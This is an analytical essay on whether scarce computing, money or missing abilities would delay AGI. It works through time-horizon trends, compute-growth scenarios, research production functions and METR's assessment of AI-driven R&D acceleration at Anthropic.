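Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether horizons depend on training compute as their model requires. They compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share nearly the same methods. Ten times as much compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and this relationship held fairly well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. But the largest models had somewhat shorter horizons than the relationship predicts, which hints at diminishing returns. The test covers only two families, and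 the researchers estimated many of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly.

### The delays in the paper

To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate as in the past. In this scenario, OpenAI's compute grows almost as fast as before until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, it keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029–30.

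| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

There is weak evidence of diminishing returns, and including them in the model makes the delays longer. The one-week horizon then arrives seven years late instead of two.

### Early and late slowdowns

The delays differ so much because a slowdown affects only the doublings that remain. Suppose AGI is seven doublings of the time horizon away and each doubling takes four months. AGI would then arrive in 28 months. If compute growth halves today, each doubling takes eight months and AGI arrives in 56 months, which is 28 months late. If compute growth halves after 24 months, only the last doubling takes eight months, and AGI arrives four months late.

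| Compute growth halves | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 8 months | Time to AGI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 7 | 56 months | 28 months |
| After 12 months | 3 | 4 | 44 months | 16 months |
| After 24 months | 6 | 1 | 32 months | 4 months |
| After 28 months | 7 | 0 | 28 months | None |

When growth in computing halves, the delay equals the time that was still left when the slowdown began. If growth halves at the end of 2028, a forecaster who had expected AGI in April 2029 should add four months, while one who had expected it at the end of 2044 should add 16 years. A bottleneck delays AGI only if it takes effect before AI reaches the threshold, and the earlier it takes effect, the longer the delay.

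The same reasoning explains why delays are longer at higher reliability. The early Mythos model had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about three hours, which is at least 2.4 doublings shorter. Reaching any milestone at 80% success therefore takes about 2.4 more doublings than reaching it at 50%. These extra doublings come last, so they are the most likely to fall in the slow period.

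### The formula and the data from 2026

The formula has not fitted recent progress well. Horizons have doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year since 2020. For the formula to explain the faster doubling, that growth would have had to speed up to roughly 17-fold a year (5^(7/4)). There is no sign of that, and growth in the computing power of newly sold chips slowed after 2023.

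The change came with reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers had found a better use for their compute, which the paper's model can't predict. This might be a one-off gain, after which horizons go back to doubling every seven months, or a lasting improvement in what developers get from each increase in compute.

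If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, most of the paper's delays disappear. Starting from the Mythos results of March 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in spring 2027 and at 80% success in about February 2028. In the paper's scenario, growth in compute slows around 2028, so the first milestone would not be delayed and the second barely would be, compared with the paper's delays of four and seven years. Diminishing returns could still bring back some of the delay, and horizons longer than a month could still arrive late.

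OpenAI has raised its planned spending on computing through 2030 from about $600 billion to $856 billion, though Stan warns that part of the increase may come from counting infrastructure that the earlier figure left out. A larger total doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the formula uses growth rates. According to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. Adding the $45 billion cash burn gives costs of about $80 billion that year. If computing makes up 77% of those costs, its share in OpenAI's plan through 2030, OpenAI is spending about $61 billion on it in 2026. That spending would have to grow by about 53% a year to reach a total of $856 billion by 2030.

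Computing power per dollar is rising by 49% a year, so OpenAI's capacity would grow about 2.3-fold a year. It is now growing about 4.5-fold a year, if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling annually. In logarithmic terms, growth would fall to slightly more than half its present rate, close to the halving in the example above. The slowdown could start before 2028, because the same figures imply that OpenAI's total costs will rise by only about 80% in 2027. This is a rough calculation for one company, and the total includes computing for customers as well as research. But it suggests that the paper was right to expect a slowdown, even though OpenAI now plans to spend much more.

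*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI development, uses a newer model that gives shorter delays for the same slowdown. In this model, the pace of progress depends on how much compute goes into research, not on how fast that amount is growing. Four times as much research compute doubles the pace. If compute stops growing, progress therefore continues, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model it gradually fades.

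*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every 12 months instead, the same 28-month stretch would take about 38 months, a delay of 10 months, compared with 28 in Whitfill and colleagues' model. This newer model begins only once an Automated Coder exists, and it assumes that research gets easier as AI improves. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, each improvement can be harder to find than the last, and only more compute offsets this. The size of the delay therefore depends partly on whether AI's ability to find ideas improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

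### Gains that developers can't repeat cheaply

Toby Ord gives a reason to expect slower progress even if the supply of compute kept growing as fast as before. He thinks much of the recent progress came from moving compute into two activities. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and developers adjust it to favour the approaches that succeed. The other is letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Both were cheap to increase at first because they had been using almost no compute.

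In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimates how much training and longer reasoning each contributed to a reasoning model's improvement. He compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumes Anthropic built it from. He estimates how well the reasoning model would do if it wrote no more than the earlier one. He attributes any improvement at that length to the training itself, and the rest to longer reasoning.

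| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as much. The extra writing uses more computing every time the model answers, whereas training does not have to be repeated for each answer.

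Reinforcement learning uses compute only once, during training, but Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that it improves models little for the compute it uses. In two charts that OpenAI published with o1, giving the model 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a million times as much.

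Developers could afford large increases in reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of training. If it costs 1% as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by about 9%. Once it costs as much as the rest, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI seems to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord expected that other companies might get one more jump in reasoning from a tenfold increase, after which further increases would no longer be cheap.

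Ord also thinks rising costs make the time-horizon trend look better than it is. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares agents with a software engineer who costs about $120 an hour. At their most efficient, agents cost between $0.40 and $40 for each hour of human work they replaced. But o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, half of which it failed. The prices for OpenAI's models were partly estimates, and Ord suspects they were several times too high.

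Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that high prices don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer 27% of the FrontierMath problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same range for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, although it relies partly on Epoch AI's data. Like Ord, it finds that much of the progress on difficult tests has required more expensive models.

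If an ability first appears at ten times the affordable price, falling prices make it affordable in about 12 to 17 months. Under a definition of AGI with a price limit, such as LEAP's, high costs would therefore delay AGI by a year or so without slowing progress in what AI can do. The delay would grow if each new ability started further above the affordable price than the last. A high price might also be worth paying, because a finished project can be worth more than the separate hours of work in it. *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* raises this objection to valuing a task only by its length.

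Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, so Ord inferred the scale from a few points. Other researchers have more than doubled the gain from extra reinforcement learning with a better method, though they used much less compute than o1 did. But Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning provides much of the benefit and that the cost can be high at first. It also warns that cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones may do better on benchmarks than at real work.

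In 2026 time horizons kept doubling about every four months, and costs don't seem to have become prohibitive. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project, or about $5 for each hour the freelancers needed. Only 15.8% of the projects succeeded, so the cost could be as high as $33 per hour of acceptable work, which is still well below the software engineer's $120.

These results count against an early slowdown, but they don't refute Ord, who had allowed for one more jump and now expects the slowing to begin in 2027. Developers may also have found another efficient way to use compute, as Wiblin thought they might in January 2026. In that case Ord could be right about reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but wrong to expect slower progress overall. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell.

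### AGI by 2030 or slower progress

Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that we will either have AGI by about 2030 or see progress slow. AI companies have grown quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and skilled people from the rest of the economy, and they can't do this indefinitely. Todd expected growth in these inputs to slow between about 2028 and 2032 unless AI was earning enough to pay for much larger investments or doing much of the research itself. He thought the two outcomes about equally likely, though his estimate of the chance of AGI by about 2030 varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

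Wiblin similarly argues that the next increase in scale could by then require spending $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train a single model. He still thinks AGI would almost certainly come eventually, but progress would depend on building more chip factories and making each chip more efficient.

Todd estimated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, with compute growing fourfold and methods becoming three times as efficient. If compute and efficiency each grew by only 50% a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and take about three times as long to increase by the same factor.

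Slower growth in computing affects the chance of AGI in each year. Nobody knows how many more doublings AGI requires, so a forecaster has to spread the probability over many possible numbers. The faster AI improves, the more of these numbers it passes each year. The yearly chance can rise as AI gets closer to the numbers the forecaster finds most plausible, then drop when progress slows and AI passes fewer of them. In the invented example below, AI goes through three doublings a year, and in the last column the pace halves at the start of 2030.

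| Year in which AGI arrives | Chance with steady progress | Chance with half the pace from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 15% |
| 2029 | 20% | 20% |
| 2030 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 2031 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 2032 | 8% | 5% |
| 2033 | 6% | 5% |
| Later or never | 16% | 30% |

The slowdown delays the median by only four months, from about the end of April 2030 to the end of August. This is because most of the doublings before the median date are already complete when the slowdown starts, as in the earlier example where compute growth halved after 24 months. But the date by which AGI is 80% likely to have arrived moves by more than three years, from spring 2033 to summer 2036 if the yearly chance keeps falling gradually. The chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2033 nearly doubles.

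If a forecaster's median is well after 2030, the slowdown would push it much later. But adding a delay to a forecast that already accounts for the slowdown would count it twice. LEAP's experts may have chosen 2050 partly because they expect computing to grow more slowly, and the AI Futures Project builds slower growth into its model.

Todd's argument also depends on how compute affects research. Even after growth slows, developers in the 2030s would have far more compute than they have now. If the pace of research depends on the total amount of compute, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, progress would keep speeding up after 2030, though less quickly. The yearly chance of AGI might then level off or keep rising, and the tail of the forecast would be shorter than Todd's argument implies.

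## Can AI that does AI research make up for scarce computing?

An AI company that can't buy enough chips can try to raise its effective compute by finding better methods, and AI agents now do part of that work. But researchers can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it, which also takes chips. Forecasters disagree about how far extra research labour, human or artificial, can replace extra experiments.

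### Labour and experiments

A laboratory with 100 researchers might have enough chips for 50 experiments a week. If AI did the work of another 900 researchers, the laboratory would have ten times the labour but the same number of chips. The larger workforce could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and write code that wastes less computing, but at some point most of it would be waiting for chips.

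Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = L^a × K^(1−a)

Here Y is research output (the rate at which the laboratory improves its methods), L is labour, K is compute for experiments and a is the weight of labour. If both inputs have equal weight, ten times the labour on the same chips multiplies output by 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 3.2 again, without limit.

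The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for a limit:

Y = (a × L^ρ + (1−a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so with equal weights and the other input fixed, ten times the labour gives 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the output. Even infinite labour would only double output, because the first term in the brackets would fall to zero, leaving 1/0.5 = 2. As σ approaches 1, the CES function approaches the Cobb-Douglas function.

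| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | About 500 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

With ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.7 and 1 give fairly similar results, which would be hard to tell apart in messy data. With 100 times the labour, the results differ by a factor of almost three. A company's gains from a moderate amount of AI help are therefore a poor guide to its gains from far more. The limits also depend on the weights. If labour starts with a weight of 0.7, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 is 3.3 instead of 2.

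AI labour needs chips. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so a shortage of chips limits both the AI labour and the experiments, unless better methods reduce the computing that agents need.

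### Attempts to measure the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that responds by buying far more compute per researcher can evidently replace one with the other.

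Their two models gave opposite answers. When they measured research compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means that labour can easily replace compute. In the other model, they assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the best models of the day. Those models had grown enormously, so the number of experiments of that size that the companies could run grew much less than their compute did. Under that assumption, the estimate fell to about zero, which would make extra labour almost useless without extra chips.

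The two estimates conflict because it is unclear whether a method that works in a small model will also work in a large one. Developers test many ideas on small models first, but some improvements appear or vanish only at full size. The true value is probably between the two estimates, but data on four companies isn't enough to determine where.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under every standard model he tried, coding agents alone must then have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would only free enough time to do twice as much of everything, so the researcher would write at most twice as much code, not eight times as much. With a Cobb-Douglas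 function, eight times as much code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output.

Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. One commenter on Kwa's post objected that programmers may be trying more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Other researchers at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His calculation also concerns a different kind of substitution, between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. Even if he is right, experiments could still limit the laboratory's progress.

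### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how the two inputs combine in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on the company's training efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

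METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement of this speedup uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

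Three of the models behind this figure are not public. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic made the same comparison without the newest models and got a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version still gave a result of about two, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI).

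METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez's account of the public reasoning, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to program for hours without help.

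Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom makes progress by itself. Rodriguez quotes one researcher as saying that they find promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This saves labour but takes more experiments, so it would help least in a laboratory short of chips.

In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

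METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

### Doubts about the doubling

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that matters most for forecasting the effects of scarce computing. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that the evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted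 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gives a reasonable motive for them, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster.

Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part it was allowed to publish. Both could be right, but the published scores alone are good evidence of some acceleration and weaker evidence of a doubling.

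Anthropic's earlier slow progress may also make its recent progress look fast. METR lists this among the ways it could have overestimated the acceleration, and the speed-up is smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of other companies. Epoch AI's index for the best publicly known model has risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. If AI research were speeding up in the same way at every leading company, that index should eventually rise faster too. The delay before companies release their models could explain why it hasn't yet.

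Nearly all the scores come from tasks that a computer can easily grade. METR doesn't know how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at broader or vaguer work, which makes up much of the economy. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. It points out that scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, although AI has started to solve famous open problems, as Rodriguez reports. METR also says it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

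Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's view without fully confirming it. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold.

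Anthropic based this decision on its overall pace and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones, so the announcement is better read as a forecast than as a second measurement. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI still can't build its own successor but may be able to soon. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

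### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI must be helping each researcher by a factor of about ten. Ajeya Cotra based this estimate on the public conclusions of METR's assessment, which she did not work on or see in full.

She starts with training compute. If it grows no faster than before, all the acceleration in effective compute must come from better methods. Doubling overall progress then requires methods to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

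Next she uses a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and compute for experiments equal weight. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A laboratory normally offsets this by hiring people and adding chips, but at double speed it reaches the harder ideas before the extra people and chips arrive, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the pace. Cotra guesses that this raises the requirement to about ten. The 1.6-fold annual growth of OpenAI's staff allows a rough check. After a year at double speed, a laboratory reaches ideas it would normally reach after two years of hiring. Making up for the missing year of hiring raises a requirement of 6 to nearly 10 (6 × 1.6). The missing year of growth in computing would raise it further,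 and an acceleration that began only a few months ago would raise it less.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. That is far more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people working on one problem don't finish it ten times sooner.

Earlier estimates followed the same steps in reverse and were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. For example, if all research labour became 1.5 times as productive, methods would improve √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as fast. If better methods account for 70% of progress, overall progress would then be 1 + 0.7 × 0.22 ≈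 1.15 times as fast.

The next table shows how much labour each overall pace requires, using the same 70% share and leaving out Cotra's last step.

| Overall pace | Improvement in methods | Labour needed, Cobb-Douglas | Labour needed, elasticity 0.7 | Labour needed, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.7 times | 2 times | 4 times | 5.4 times | No amount is enough |
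| 2 times | 2.4 times | 6 times | 10 times | No amount is enough |
| 3 times | 3.9 times | 15 times | About 140 times | No amount is enough |

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, an elasticity as low as 0.5 is hard to believe, at least with equal weights. METR's finding is therefore some evidence that compute for experiments is not a hard limit at today's level of AI help. But a pace of 1.3 times the original, which METR also considers possible, fits every column. Anthropic might also have given experiments an unusually large share of its chips, which METR's published finding on compute doesn't rule out because it concerns training. Extra experiments would reduce the labour needed to explain the same pace.

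Cotra finds it striking that her answer is close to the 12-fold uplift in the staff polls, though METR's low opinion of those polls makes the match less impressive. Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold uplift very unlikely. An uplift that large would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who did four hours' work in every hour without it. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller effect in 2026, now says he was seriously wrong, according to Rodriguez.

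### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues used METR's central estimates to calculate how much faster progress would be because of AI alone. They counted 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. They estimate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would follow.

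| What the forecasters extended | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further automation |
| The productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research AI leads | Late 2027 | The last tasks may be the hardest |
| The growing speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on when the speed-up began |
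| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 | Assumes that acceleration sustains itself |
| The AI Futures Model, limited to futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Relies on futures the group had thought unlikely |

Research taste matters a great deal when chips are scarce, because a researcher whose experiments succeed twice as often needs half as many of them. The evidence about AI's research taste is especially thin. According to Lifland and colleagues, AI already had the taste of an average researcher in September 2026 in the median simulated future that matches METR's estimate. In Redwood Research's trials in the spring, however, agents had trouble finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. If AI's taste is still poor, the acceleration at Anthropic must come mostly from faster engineering, which is limited sooner by how many experiments can be run.

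The method based on Anthropic's figures uses a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of research work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended the same data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. But none of the work had reached AL5 by August. An AI that completes tasks set by people is still some way from one a company would choose over its best researchers, because someone has to decide which tasks are worth doing.

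These methods share much of their evidence. METR's estimate, the staff polls and the AL4 figures all come from Anthropic, so an error in the company's self-assessment could affect most of the table. If the true overall acceleration is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.23. Greenblatt had expected about that much for 2026, so there would be little reason to move a forecast to 2027.

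### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Some researchers expect a software-only singularity, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. In 2025 Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* described estimates, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought Research, thought capabilities could increase a thousandfold within a year.

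Whether progress speeds up depends on whether research output grows faster than the amount of research each further improvement requires. Suppose AI does all the research and a new method halves the computing needed to run it. The same chips then run twice as many AI researchers. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on researchers and computing, research output rises by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.25 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.25/1.41 ≈ 88% as long, and progress speeds up. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research, it takes about 6% longer than the last, and progress gradually slows.

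At an elasticity of 0.5, with the number of experiments fixed, the first doubling of AI labour raises research output by a factor of 1.33, the second by 1.2 and the third by 1.11. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.25 times as much research as the one before, progress speeds up once and then keeps slowing down.

Better methods could ease this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a training run needs half as much compute to reach the same performance, the same chips can run twice as many tests at that level. This helps less if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models, since those keep growing. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether testing at that scale is necessary.

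In their study of compute slowdowns, Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no software-only singularity. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed on METR's website a newer paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. METR's findings make it hard to justify ruling out this feedback from the start, though it may still prove too weak to sustain itself.

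Cotra thinks it is natural to expect AI progress to compound, because each improvement in AI speeds up the people who make the next one. A simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. METR did not find strong diminishing returns, which gives her view some support. But computing power at Anthropic and its rivals was growing quickly throughout METR's assessment, and that growth could hide a limit that would stop a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips.

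Ramez Naam's comparison of tests with real work counts against fast compounding. If OpenAI's agents can reliably complete only short pieces of its researchers' work, people still have to connect and check those pieces, and adding agents doesn't give them more time to do it. His findings make a tenfold uplift across all of a researcher's work seem high, at least at OpenAI, but they don't contradict METR, because an assistant that often fails can still save a great deal of time.

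### If computing grows more slowly

Revenue from AI could also ease a shortage of computing by funding more of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a cycle in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute. In spring 2026 the leading companies' revenue was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. But more revenue can't increase the supply of memory chips until new factories open, and growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed later in the year.

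A rough calculation shows how much of a slowdown in computing growth AI research could offset. Todd's 2025 estimate that effective compute grows 12-fold a year amounts to about 3.6 doublings, 2 from more computing and 1.6 from better methods. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the total rises to about 6.1 doublings a year, 4.1 of them from better methods.

| Growth in computing | Doublings a year if AI speeds up progress 1.7 times | Doublings a year if AI speeds up progress 1.23 times |
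|---|---|---|
| Continues | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| Halves | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Stops | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Without help from AI, the figure was 3.6. At METR's central estimate, effective compute would still grow faster than it used to even if computing stopped growing. At the low end of METR's range, AI's help would almost make up for a halving of the growth in computing, but not for a complete stop.

The table assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace during a slowdown in computing, but researchers need the scarce chips to test those methods. If computing for experiments grows more slowly while ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to supply a growing amount of labour to maintain that pace. It could do so for a long time if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is near 1, but at 0.5 no amount of labour would be enough for long. A developer could move some chips from serving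 customers to running experiments, but it would lose some of the revenue that pays for new chips.

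## How much weight should bottleneck arguments carry?

A shortage can be real and still make little difference to when AGI arrives, so knowing that something is scarce isn't enough to judge how far it should move a forecast. In 2022 researchers predicted that AI developers would soon run out of the best human writing to train on. By one measure they did run out, and AI then improved faster than before.

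### Four tests

A good first step is to name the quantity that runs short. "There aren't enough chips" might mean that the world's computing power has stopped growing, that it is growing more slowly, or that one company can't get the share it wants. If only one company lacks chips, its rivals can still build AGI on schedule.

Timing matters just as much, because a shortage delays AGI only if it binds (actually limits progress) before AGI arrives.

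A forecaster also has to decide how strongly progress depends on the scarce input. A chip shortage, for example, slows progress less if extra research labour can replace experiments.

The last test is what a workaround costs. On-site gas power is cheap compared with chips, so a long wait for a grid connection rarely stops a project. But spending more doesn't guarantee a workaround when nobody knows how to solve the problem.

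| Test | Chips | Money | Missing abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs short | Memory, so computing power grows more slowly | Investment beyond what the largest companies earn | Learning on the job, judgement on work that is hard to check |
| When it binds | Through 2027 and perhaps 2028 | Probably before 2029 | Now, until developers supply the ability |
| How strongly progress depends on it | Strongly, unless AI research makes up for it | Only through the chips and staff it pays for | Completely, if the definition of AGI requires the ability |
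| Cost of the workaround | Higher prices, which AI companies have been able to pay | Much higher revenue, or investors willing to wait | Unknown |

Chips and money have measurable growth rates, so a forecaster can calculate how long a shortage of either would delay AGI. Missing abilities could cause a much longer delay, but nobody knows how far away the solutions are. A forecaster who takes the argument about missing abilities seriously should spread probability over more years, including some early ones, instead of adding a fixed number of years to the date.

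### The shortage of training text

Language models do most of their early learning by predicting text, in a stage called pre-training. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers get the most from their compute when the model and its training text grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A run with 100 times as much compute therefore needs ten times as much text, and people don't write nearly fast enough to keep up.

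Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. Their two methods gave median dates for this in early and mid-2024. They expected lower-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

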